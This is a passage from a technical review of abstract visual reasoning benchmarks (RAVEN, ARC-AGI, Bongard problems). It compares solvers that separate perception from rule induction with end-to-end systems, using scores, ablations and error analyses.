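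ALANS also improves with perfect perception, from 78.5% to 93.5% on I-RAVEN and from 65.4% to 87.5% on the tests with missing rules. Its remaining errors come from the reasoner, which has to infer more than NVSA's does.

A language model can also act as the reasoner if it receives the attributes as text. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues cite results in which GPT-3 averaged 86.5% on I-RAVEN without any training on matrices. With one object per panel, GPT-3 scored 86.4% when each attribute had its own prompt and 80.8% when a single prompt contained them all. In Hersche and colleagues' own tests, it had most trouble with arithmetic, scoring 71.6% for size and 65.8% for colour. Adding ten solved examples of arithmetic on another attribute made it worse, though they tried this on only 50 problems. GPT-3 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

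### How much noise can a reasoner tolerate?

NVSA solved 96.3% of the 3×3 problems on RAVEN, and its separately trained perception module read 98.6% of the panels in them correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read all eight panels of a matrix correctly only 89% of the time. NVSA can still solve a matrix after misreading a panel, because the error may affect only one object or attribute and the right candidate can still be the closest match.

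Noise does more damage when panels contain more objects. Zhang, Jia and colleagues trained PrAE only on the 2×2 grid and then tested it on every layout. On RAVEN, it identified object sizes correctly 71.3% of the time in the 2×2 grid and 71.4% in the 3×3 grid. But it found the correct rule for size 90.5% of the time in the 2×2 grid and only 65.3% in the 3×3 grid. This happens because PrAE multiplies the probabilities for each object. If it gives each object a 90% chance of being small, the chance that they are all small is 66% for four objects and 39% for nine. On I-RAVEN, PrAE solved 97% of problems with one object above another but only 46% of those with a 3×3 grid.

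A system can perceive a shape correctly and still infer the wrong rule if its perception is uncertain. In the tests with missing rules, on RAVEN's answers, ALANS identified the right shape 98.5% of the time but the form of the rule for shape only 72% of the time. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the probability assigned to wrong shapes, which enters the calculation even when the most likely shape is right. They suggest sampling a single value for each attribute instead, but expect this to make joint training harder because it would be less clear which part of the system had caused an error.

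## Which kind of system does better on ARC?

A programmer can list every kind of rule in advance for Raven's matrices, but not for ARC, where each task has its own rule. Perception is easier on ARC, though, because it mostly consists of grouping the cells.

Scores come from two versions of the benchmark and several sets of tasks. ARC-AGI-1, the original version, has 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120, plus another 120 in a "semi-private" set that the organisers use for the official leaderboard (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). The yearly Kaggle competition picks its winners on a separate, fully private set. A solver can score differently on each set, so a gap of a few points between scores from different sets is weak evidence that one solver is better than another.

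### Early systems that started from objects

Symbolic search dominated the first few years of ARC. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), many of the symbolic solvers tried every program up to a certain length.

ARGA, which Yudong Xu, Elias Khalil and Scott Sanner presented in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022), adds a perception stage before the search. It turns each grid into a graph, with objects as nodes and their relations as edges, then looks for a program that selects some of the nodes and changes them. For the three-block task, the program would select the largest node and make it red. ARGA can search with several ways of grouping cells into objects, so it can still solve a task when one grouping is wrong. The researchers chose 160 tasks that involve objects, and ARGA solved 57 of them. The winning program from the 2020 Kaggle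 competition solved slightly more but had to try far more candidates.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested whether object descriptions also help a language model. GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 simple ARC tasks when given the grids as text. With object descriptions made by ARGA's method, it solved nearly twice as many. Part of the reason is that text runs in one direction. In a grid ten cells wide, a cell and the one below it are ten places apart in the text, so a vertical bar is harder to recognise than a horizontal one. The object list removes this problem. This is good evidence that descriptions helped GPT-4 on easy tasks with clear objects, but a model that handles two dimensions better would gain less from them.

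A solver's score can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The vector-symbolic solver of 2025, whose design is close to strict separation, scored 94.5% on Sort-of-ARC, a set of simple object puzzles, but only 3.0% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It finds its own rules, but only ones that its object operations can express.

### The CoreThink system, stage by stage

The solver that Das and colleagues built at the company CoreThink AI works in four stages.

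1. **Finding objects.** Ordinary code lists the objects by the method used on the three-block task, and also records their enclosed holes. Claude Opus 4, a language model, adds descriptions of shapes and settles ambiguous cases.
2. **Proposing operations.** A second language model, o4-mini, compares the input and output of each demonstration. For each of the 22 operations in the DSL, such as "fill the cavity" or "let objects fall", it decides whether the operation applies and with what settings.
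3. **Checking for consistency.** The system repeats stage 2 five times for each demonstration and keeps the three operations it detects most often. If an operation can run as a program, the system compares its result with the true output.
4. **Answering.** A third language model, Grok-4, receives the demonstrations, the test input and a hint based on the surviving operations. It answers between three and ten times, and the system takes a vote on the colour of each cell.

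Cavities show why stage 1 needs a language model. The formal definition of a cavity is a patch of background that doesn't touch the edge of the object's bounding box, so the inside of a U doesn't count. Yet the cavity-filling operation lists U-shaped and V-shaped objects among those it can fill. So whether the inside of a U is a cavity depends on the rule, as critics of separation would expect, and the DSL's designers had to anticipate this.

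The check in stage 3 is often weaker than running a program, because most proposals from o4-mini are descriptions rather than complete programs. For descriptions, the system checks only that the proposal refers to real objects and colours, is compatible with the changes in the demonstration, and recurs across demonstrations. A wrong operation can pass if it looks plausible in every demonstration.

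The vote in stage 4 can also produce a row that none of the attempts proposed. If three attempts predict 2 2 0, 2 0 2 and 0 2 2, each position has two votes for colour 2, so the result is 2 2 2.

### What did the hints add?

Das and colleagues removed the hints and the voting in turn and tested each version on the 120 public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The last column shows each percentage as a number of tasks. Some of these numbers are not whole, probably because of partial credit for tasks with several test inputs.

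| Version | Score (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4, one answer | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| With voting only | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| With hints only | 20.5 | 24.6 |
| With hints and voting | 24.4 | 29.3 |
| Berman's solver | 26.6 | 31.9 |
| Both solvers combined | 30.8 | 37.0 |

Hints add 5.5 points without voting and 6.9 with it, or about seven to eight tasks. How convincing this is depends on how many tasks the system solved only with hints and how many it solved only without them, which Das and colleagues don't report. If it solved eight only with hints and none only without, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the split was twelve to four, luck alone would produce one at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

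Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that separating perception from rule induction caused it. Grok-4 still receives the raw grids, and so does o4-mini in stage 2. One version of the final prompt also gives Grok-4 the steps of the rule, with an instruction to follow them exactly. Grok-4 might have done just as well with those steps and no object list.

The hints also add computation and two more models. A task with three demonstrations needs 15 calls to o4-mini before Grok-4 starts. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations are not fully matched for compute. They rely instead on a comparison with other language models that they describe as token-matched, but the token counts they publish are for a different benchmark, KiVA. The scores they list also come from different sets of tasks. CoreThink's 24.4% is from the public tasks, while the scores for Grok-4 (16.0%) and the software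 engineer Jeremy Berman's solver (29.4%) are from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. A more informative experiment would give the same three models the same number of tokens for hints without an object list.

Das and colleagues write that the system working alone solved 37 tasks, 33 through the DSL and 4 through a fallback, but this count doesn't match the reported scores. Solving 37 of 120 tasks gives 30.8%, which is the combined score, while the system's own score of 24.4% is about 29 tasks. The count can't describe the combined system either, because a solver that gets 29 tasks right can't contribute 33 correct answers. It might include tasks where only some of the outputs were right, though there would have to be about 15 of those. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the count is not good evidence that the DSL was responsible for most of the successes.

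The combined system pairs another solver with the one Berman describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, which writes its rules in plain English. In Berman's solver, a language model proposes instructions, applies them to the demonstration inputs, and revises those whose results come closest to the true outputs. It uses no object list and no DSL. Each of the two solvers supplies two answers, and Grok-4 picks two of the four.

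On its own, Berman's solver outscored CoreThink's by fewer than three tasks. More importantly, each solved tasks the other didn't. CoreThink's unique successes typically involved cavities, structured fills and symmetry, which its DSL covers. Berman's often involved grouping the objects differently. We would expect this if a fixed description helps when it suits the rule and gets in the way when it doesn't.

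### Is it better to write a rule or predict the grid?

A cleaner experiment tested whether a solver should state its rule at all. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues trained two language models with the same architecture on the same problems. One learned to write a Python program that explains the demonstrations, and the other learned to predict the output grid directly.

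The two models solved different tasks. The program writer was better at exact calculations and at combining several concepts, such as counting the blocks and then drawing a line of that length. The direct model was better when the concept was perceptual and hard to define, such as cleaning up a noisy shape. Li and colleagues then combined them by using a program if one fit all the demonstrations and a direct prediction otherwise. This raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 to about 57%, close to the human average.

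The two models had the same architecture and training problems, so the difference must come mainly from the form of the answer. The experiment supports combining induction with transduction, but it isn't direct evidence for or against separating perception from rule induction, because neither model had a separate perception stage. It does suggest that symbolic descriptions are likely to fail on concepts that are hard to express in Python, since those are probably also hard to express as properties in an object list.

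Berman had moved in the same direction by replacing Python with English. His earlier solver, which wrote Python, scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, and the English version scored 79.6%. But he also changed the underlying model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok-4, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching to English.

Systems that write programs don't always do well on ARC. SOAR, a 2025 system, trains a language model on its own attempts at writing programs, and according to ARC Prize it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made DSL. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes spending three months trying to extend this approach to ARC-AGI-2 and finishing with a score of 1.67%, or about 2 tasks in 120.

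A stronger model quickly changed that. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system built by the company Poetiq that has a language model write code for each task, runs the code, and corrects errors. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the system scored 54% on the semi-private tasks at about $31 per task, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at about $77.

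### Can a vision network do without an object list?

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a paper by Hu, Cy and colleagues from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, is the most direct challenge to separation. Its system, VARC, treats an ARC task as turning one image into another, much like colouring each pixel of a photograph according to what it shows. VARC has no object finder, DSL or language model, and it produces no explicit rule.

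VARC places each grid on a larger canvas of 64 by 64 cells and divides the canvas into patches of two by two cells. A vision transformer, a standard image network, then predicts the colour of every output cell. A vector called a task token identifies the task. Each of the 400 training tasks has its own token, and the tasks share the rest of the network.

A new task starts with a random token, so the network has to learn the rule from the demonstrations. It does this through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the task's own demonstrations before it answers. Three demonstrations would be too few, so VARC also makes copies with the grids flipped or rotated and the colours exchanged. With 50 altered copies, the original and 100 passes through the data, the network trains on

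3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300

examples. The same change applies to every grid in a copy, so the copy is still a consistent task, even if its rule is different. If blocks fall down in the original, for example, they may move left in a rotated copy.

After this training, VARC predicts an answer for each of 510 differently placed and resized versions of the test input, then takes a vote among the complete predicted grids. A single model with 18 million parameters scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1. An ensemble scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person (60.2%).

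Hu and colleagues also measured how much the network's built-in visual assumptions contribute. Each row adds one change to the version above it.

| Change | ARC-AGI-1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 26.8 |
| Gives each cell a row and column position | 32.8 |
| Uses relative positions in two dimensions | 43.0 |
| Combines cells into patches on a larger canvas | 45.4 |
| Shifts grids around the canvas in training | 48.3 |
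| Also resizes grids in training | 54.5 |

These changes doubled the score, so supporters of separation are right that perception matters a great deal on ARC. But the changes only make it easier for the network to learn that nearby cells belong together and that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows, and none of them produces a list of objects. How much each change contributed is less certain because the effects overlap. For instance, removing two-dimensional relative positions from the finished system lowered the score by only 3.5 points.

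VARC did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, with 8.3% for one model and 11.1% for the ensemble. It trained only on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, whereas CoreThink relied on models that had learned from a large part of the internet. Hu and colleagues list Grok-4 as having 1.7 trillion parameters, more than 90,000 times as many as VARC. CoreThink's higher score therefore doesn't show that its object list is better than VARC's approach.

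### Small networks that revise their answers

Another group of end-to-end models repeatedly improves a draft answer. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters and keeps two sets of numbers, one for its current answer and one for its intermediate work. It runs the same small network over both many times. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3%. It also cites a larger model, URM, that reached 53.8% and 16.0% with only one attempt per task.

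These models need little computing power. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

The vision and recursive systems trained on different data, so it is too early to conclude from these scores that the vision design is better, as Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) show in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. The original VARC trained on hundreds of thousands of extra examples from RE-ARC, a library of programs that generate new examples of the training tasks. TRM didn't use these examples, but it trained on the demonstrations of all the test tasks together.

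When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck removed both advantages and gave the models the same amounts of training, VARC's best score was 40.0% and TRM's was 37.5%. They decline to rank the two because VARC has more than twice as many parameters and each result comes from a single run. More test-time training helped both models in every comparison.

The models differed much more when they had no earlier training and learned each task from its demonstrations alone. VARC then solved up to 35.5% of the tasks, and TRM up to 19.6%. So VARC can learn the rules of about a third of these tasks from a few examples and its built-in visual assumptions, without an explicit scene description. Rapid learning from few examples was one of the main arguments for using such a description.

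RE-ARC complicates this argument a little, because someone had to work out the rule of each training task to write a program that generates examples of it. VARC's best scores therefore depend partly on human knowledge about rules, though that knowledge comes through the training data rather than through a DSL.

### How far does search get without a neural network?

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger took the opposite approach with AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, so it prefers short programs that make few errors. An evolutionary search alters and selects candidate programs. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the knowledge that ARC assumes, guide the search towards promising candidates.

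A preference for short programs helps to choose among rules that fit the examples, but not when the rules are equally short. In the three-block task, for instance, "most cells" and "largest bounding box" might each take one operation.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 (16 out of 120), higher than VARC's ensemble. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. The evolutionary search by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found no program that fitted all the demonstrations of any of these tasks. AlexNot and the evolutionary search use different programming languages and search methods, so the performance of symbolic search on ARC evidently depends heavily on those choices.

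Adding a language model to such a search doesn't necessarily help much. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* describes a solver by Dyachenko in which a language model writes initial programs in a small DSL and an evolutionary search improves them. Of 60 public tasks, the model solved two by itself and the search solved four more.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 Kaggle competition. NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, describes it as a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Das and colleagues list NVARC at 27.6%, so AlexNot seems to have added about four points, almost exactly as much as CoreThink's solver added to Berman's. In both cases the symbolic part solved some tasks that the neural part missed, though the benefit was smaller than the founding texts promised.

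These combinations use different solvers side by side. They don't pass a scene description from a perception network to a symbolic reasoner, and AlexNot works on the grids without help from NVARC. The gain therefore supports using several methods, but we can't conclude much from it about whether one method should handle perception for another.

### What changed in 2026?

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in 2026. IntuitionLabs reports 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March, 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, and over 95% for two systems built around language models. The Kaggle competition is harder in that solvers must run offline on limited hardware.

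The competition's results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for NVARC a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Faisal credits the year's results in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe many of the systems in this section. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. The winning score shows that a system can now solve nearly all of these tasks offline, but it is not yet evidence for or against a separate perception stage.

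Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model work independently as coding agents. Each writes programs that might transform the inputs into the outputs, runs them, and revises them. A further step inspects their solutions and corrects the candidate grids. Frieder compressed the 176-billion-parameter model to fit on four modest graphics cards. The system had twelve hours for the 240 hidden tasks, an average of about three minutes each.

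Frieder's abstract mentions no separate perception stage and attributes the result to many design choices. The system does find rules, since its agents write a program for each new task.

End-to-end training from scratch has also improved. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC achieved together. The table compares the main systems, though their ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different sets of tasks.

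| System | Separate scene description | Form of the rule | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | No | Not stated | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| VARC, one model | No | Not stated | 54.5 | 8.3 |
| AlexNot | Pattern-matchers guide the search | Program | – | 13.3 |
| CoreThink | Yes, in addition to the grids | Mostly hints | – | 24.4 |
| Berman | No | English instructions | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| Poetiq | None reported | Program | – | 54 |
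| Frieder | None reported | Program | – | 87.2 |
| Chen | Not reported | Not reported | – | 91.3 |

Systems that write programs with a strong language model now score far higher than CoreThink, but the type of system explains only part of the gap. Trelis also had language models write and test Python programs, and scored 1.67% in 2025. A year later, Frieder's broadly similar method scored more than fifty times as high, with a much better model and many other improvements. The seven or eight tasks that CoreThink gained from its hints are a small effect by comparison, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a 2026 model to see whether the hints still help.

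Coding agents may still look for objects, since a Python program can include its own object finder. But an agent can rewrite the object finder when no simple rule fits, so perception becomes part of the search for the rule.

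## How many failures of vision-language models are failures to see?

A coding agent that solves ARC tasks usually starts from exact digits, but a vision-language model often starts from a picture, which it may misread. Researchers test for misreading by replacing the picture with a description. If the same model then succeeds, it was already able to find the rule.

### What happens when a model describes each image first?

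Wang and colleagues ran this test on three datasets. Mini-ARC has ARC-style tasks on small grids, and Bongard-LOGO asks whether a new line drawing belongs with the positive or the negative examples. ACRE is the Blicket puzzle, where the solver works out which objects switch on a machine. A VLM first describes each image in isolation, and a model then solves the task with the descriptions and the images. The weaker model is GPT-4o and the stronger is o1, except on ACRE, where they are LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

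| Method | Mini-ARC | Bongard-LOGO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no descriptions | 8.05 | 62 | 22 |
| Weaker model, its own descriptions | 20.13 | 73 | 34.5 |
| Weaker model, the stronger model's descriptions | 31.54 | 80 | 82.5 |
| Stronger model, no descriptions | 52.03 | 78 | 93 |

Because the images stay available in the second stage, the gain might come from having both images and descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested this on two of the datasets by giving the model only the descriptions. It scored 70% on Bongard-LOGO and 32% on ACRE, so most of the gain remained. This setup strictly separates perception from rule induction, and the model scored higher with it than when working directly from images.

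The most striking result is on ACRE. Its questions have three possible answers (on, off and undetermined), so guessing would score about 33% if each question counts separately. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model from 2023, did no better than that with its own descriptions but reached 82.5% with GPT-4o's.

Wang and colleagues also argue that perception explains most of the gap between weaker and stronger models, because the scores in the last two rows are close on two of the datasets. The exception is Mini-ARC, where they suspect that o1's training data included the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the stronger model, the two scores were 32.9% and 34.2%. But only the weaker model had descriptions in this comparison. The experiment didn't test whether the stronger model would also improve if it described the images first, which might widen the gap again.

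A description can also include some of the reasoning. The Mini-ARC prompt includes a request for observations that will help other models discover transformation rules, and the sample description includes the remark that a repeated colour suggests "possible grouping or repetition". Deciding what to mention is part of the problem that Chalmers and colleagues criticised other programs for skipping. The prompt and the sample also refer to cells by number, as in "value 3", so the Mini-ARC models seem to have worked at least partly from digits, and "perception" there would mean finding shapes in rows of numbers.

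### How many errors start with perception?

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 50 tasks from Mini-ARC, 50 from ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. They counted misreading the demonstrations or the test input as a perception error, and finding the wrong rule or misapplying the right one as a reasoning error.

| Dataset and method | Failures | Perception | Reasoning |
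|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, no descriptions | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, no descriptions | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, no descriptions | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Without descriptions, 103 of the 120 failures (86%) began with a perception error. Better perception might have fixed fewer than that, because a model that misread the demonstrations might have failed to find the rule even if it had read them correctly. The count doesn't show this because it includes only the first error in each failure.

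The table allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. When the models used their own descriptions, perception failures fell by 41, from 103 to 62, but total failures fell by only 24 because reasoning failures doubled from 17 to 34. For every ten perception failures that the descriptions removed, about four reasoning failures took their place. On Mini-ARC, the figure was more than five in ten. If reasoning failures replaced the remaining perception failures there at the same rate, GPT-4o would still fail about half of the 50 tasks with perfect descriptions.

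The classification is also partly subjective, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In their example of a perception error, the model correctly describes the green cells as staying in place in the first demonstration, then wrongly gives the same description of the second. It may have misread the second grid, or it may have formed a rule from the first and never checked it against the second, which would be a reasoning error.

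### Is a perfect description enough?

A computer draws every Bongard-LOGO image by following a short program, so researchers can give a language model the program instead of the picture. A triangle, for example, is three lines of equal length with 120-degree turns between them. Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, tested 12 language models this way. Each problem has the usual twelve examples and one more program to classify, so guessing scores 50%. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

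| Input | Models | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Programs | 12 language models | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Programs and the rule | 12 language models | 79.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| "Visual baseline" | 4 VLMs | 62.6 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Programs and the image to classify | The same 4 VLMs | 62.4 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that the main problem is how models represent images. The large gap between the first two rows is weak evidence for this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is not one of the 12 language models. The last two rows compare the same models, and the programs do not improve results. However, it is unclear whether the paper's "visual baseline" used images or programs. If it used programs, the table never compares images with programs on the same model.

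When the models were given the programs, which describe every drawing exactly, also telling them the rule raised accuracy by about one point at most, so failing to find the rule can't explain most of the remaining errors. With both, the models still misclassified 30% of the basic problems and 39% of the human-designed ones.

The likely reason is that a program doesn't describe how the finished drawing looks. To apply a rule such as "the shape is convex", a model has to work out the shape from a list of lines and turns, which is a kind of perception. The free-form problems avoid this because the sequence of strokes defines their concepts, so the programs nearly spell out the rule. The best result, 96.2% for Phi-4-Reasoning, was on those problems.

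Even there, the models may not have relied on the rule. When Vaishnav and Tammet randomly reassigned the examples to the positive and negative sets, average accuracy on free-form problems fell only from about 78 to 70%. They suggest that the new sets can still share patterns that happen to fit the query. A positive query may also resemble half of the 12 examples whatever their labels, so a model could do fairly well by answering "positive" whenever it finds several similar programs.

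The opposite test keeps the picture and supplies the rule. *Bongard in Wonderland* tried this with classic Bongard problems and found that VLMs still made mistakes when they only had to recognise the true concept. Those mistakes are good evidence of a perception problem because the models didn't have to find the rule.

### Could the information be there but go unused?

In an earlier study, *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2025) tested GPT-4o on Bongard problems made from photographs, using three methods. The model scored 80.0% when it received all the images at once, 88.0% when it first stated a rule and then applied it, and 92.8% when it described each image separately and then reasoned from the text alone. The second method achieved more than half of the total gain without using descriptions.

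Better descriptions helped weaker models more. The smaller Llama 3.2 vision model scored 53.4% with its own descriptions and 84.2% with GPT-4o's. According to the 2026 study, relying on descriptions works poorly on Bongard-LOGO, where exact geometry is hard to put into words.

The same two researchers also contributed to a study whose results suggest the opposite. In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) looked at the vectors that a VLM's vision encoder produces before the language model processes them. They averaged the vectors of the positive images and those of the negative images separately, then assigned each new image to the nearer average. Most of the VLMs they tested did no better than this classifier, which uses no stated rule and no language model.

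Phi-3.5 Vision, for instance, answered 59.0% of the problems correctly, while the classifier scored 84.0% using Phi's image vectors. Vompa and colleagues raised Phi's accuracy to 94.2% by training extra input vectors that steer the language model but can't change how the encoder represents the images. The encoder had captured most of what the problems required, but the language model was failing to use it.

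This makes the experiments with descriptions harder to interpret, because a description might help such a model by putting information it already has into a more usable form. A two-stage test would still count the original failure as a failure of perception. The study used photographs, though, and an encoder trained on photographs may capture much less of an abstract line drawing.

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues also see rule-finding as a weakness of VLMs. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026), they use a VLM for perception and program search to find the rule, and report better results than from prompting the VLM alone.

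### Do right answers come from the right rules?

ConceptARC is a set of 480 simple ARC-style problems, each built around one concept such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the problems as text and as images, and asked for the output grid and the rule in words. They judged by hand whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong. The table gives percentages of all problems.

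| Solver | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, images | Correct grid, images and Python | Intended rule, images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

The problems are the same in both forms, so the fall from 77.1% to 5.6% must come from the change in input. This is stronger evidence of a perception problem than errors sorted by hand. Python probably helps because o3 can use it to run computer vision software on the image.

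Grid accuracy overstates the problem, as the last column shows. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. When o3 could use Python, its grid accuracy fell 46 points, from 75.6% in text to 29.2% with images. In text, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, so it got both the grid and the intended rule right on roughly 55% of all problems. With images, it stated the intended rule on 40%. Its ability to find the rule therefore seems to have dropped much less than its ability to produce the grid.

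This makes sense if finding a rule often needs only a rough view of the grid, but drawing the answer requires seeing every cell. Beger and colleagues found that the models often got even the grid's size wrong. A VLM may therefore recognise that the top and bottom objects disappear and still fail to draw the ones that remain.

Text has its own disadvantage, because the digits introduce properties that the picture doesn't have. In the problem about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but gives the wrong test output. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and a solver that sees only colours has no reason to rank green above red.

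People gave an unintended or wrong rule for only about 7% of their correct grids, though Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for another 19%. People also worked from images, so part of the difference between people and models may come from giving the models digits. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they received the problems as numbers.

### Why do models still fail when the input is text?

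In December 2024, the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar compared results on ARC-AGI-1 by grid size. Language models did much worse on larger grids, even though they received the grids as exact digits, while people did not. Bober-Irizar concluded that the models' main weakness was perception. But a larger grid makes objects harder to find in a string of digits and also requires a longer answer, with more chances for a mistake, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

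*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) also used text, with 1,600 new tasks based on ConceptARC's concepts. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs, compared with the usual one to three test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test input on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%. On 69% of the tasks, at least one tested model solved all ten, so unsolvable tasks can't explain most of Qwen3.5-27B's failures to do so.

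The model may rarely solve all ten inputs because it found a rule that works only on some grids, or because it found the right rule but made mistakes in applying it. If it always had the right rule and its mistakes were independent, it would need an accuracy of about 86% per grid to solve all ten inputs 23% of the time. Its actual accuracy was much lower, so independent mistakes in applying the right rule are not the whole explanation.

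Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on tasks about the centre of the grid but only 36% on "same or different" and 33% on counting. These weakest concepts require a solver to pick out several objects and compare them, which makes both perception and reasoning harder.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, the vision network from the previous section, on the new tasks. With three demonstrations per task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 per task, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten inputs on 58% of the tasks, more than any of the language models. The test grids were no easier to perceive, so many of the earlier failures probably came from learning a rule that was too narrow. But VARC learned everything from these examples, so the extra ones may also have improved its perception of the grids.

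Mondorf and colleagues then examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents tasks internally. In its early layers, tasks with a similar layout have similar representations. In later layers, tasks that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, have more similar representations. The researchers also found this grouping by operation in the middle layers when they compared only tasks with similar-looking grids. An end-to-end model may therefore learn to do something like perceive the scene first and then represent the rule, although the researchers haven't shown that the model uses these representations to answer.

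*A2RBench* (2026) attributes language models' failures to abstraction rather than execution. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 40.9%, and GPT-5 did 17.7% worse when the tasks used different symbols but the same rules. *A2RBench* separates finding a rule from carrying it out, whereas Wang and colleagues separate perception from reasoning, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. A misread demonstration could count as a failure of abstraction in *A2RBench* and a perception error in Wang and colleagues' study.

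### Can a model switch between images and text?

Since images and text have different weaknesses, a solver could use each where it works better. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) introduced vision-language synergy reasoning, in which a model finds the rule from pictures of the grids and then applies it to the grids written as digits. In a related method, the model checks a picture of its answer against the demonstrations and tries again if they look inconsistent.

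The paper reports a modest gain of up to about four points over using text alone. This fits the ConceptARC results, where models could often find a rule from images but were very poor at producing an exact grid from them. The model can compare all the demonstrations while it looks at them, so the method does not strictly separate perception from rule induction.

Langenfeld and colleagues' system for solving Bongard problems similarly expresses concepts in both words and code. It exceeded average human accuracy, and they believe it is the first system to do so.

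### Do current models still have trouble seeing?

Most of the experiments above used models from 2023 to 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A more recent test suggests that perception is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

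These are not rule-induction tasks, because each question tells the model what to work out. The 73% also depends on which questions Kelly and colleagues included, since a test with more pictures would produce more visual errors. The figure is evidence that current models still misread images, but it doesn't measure what share of their failures on ARC or Bongard problems begins with a misreading.

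## Does separation work beyond static grid puzzles?

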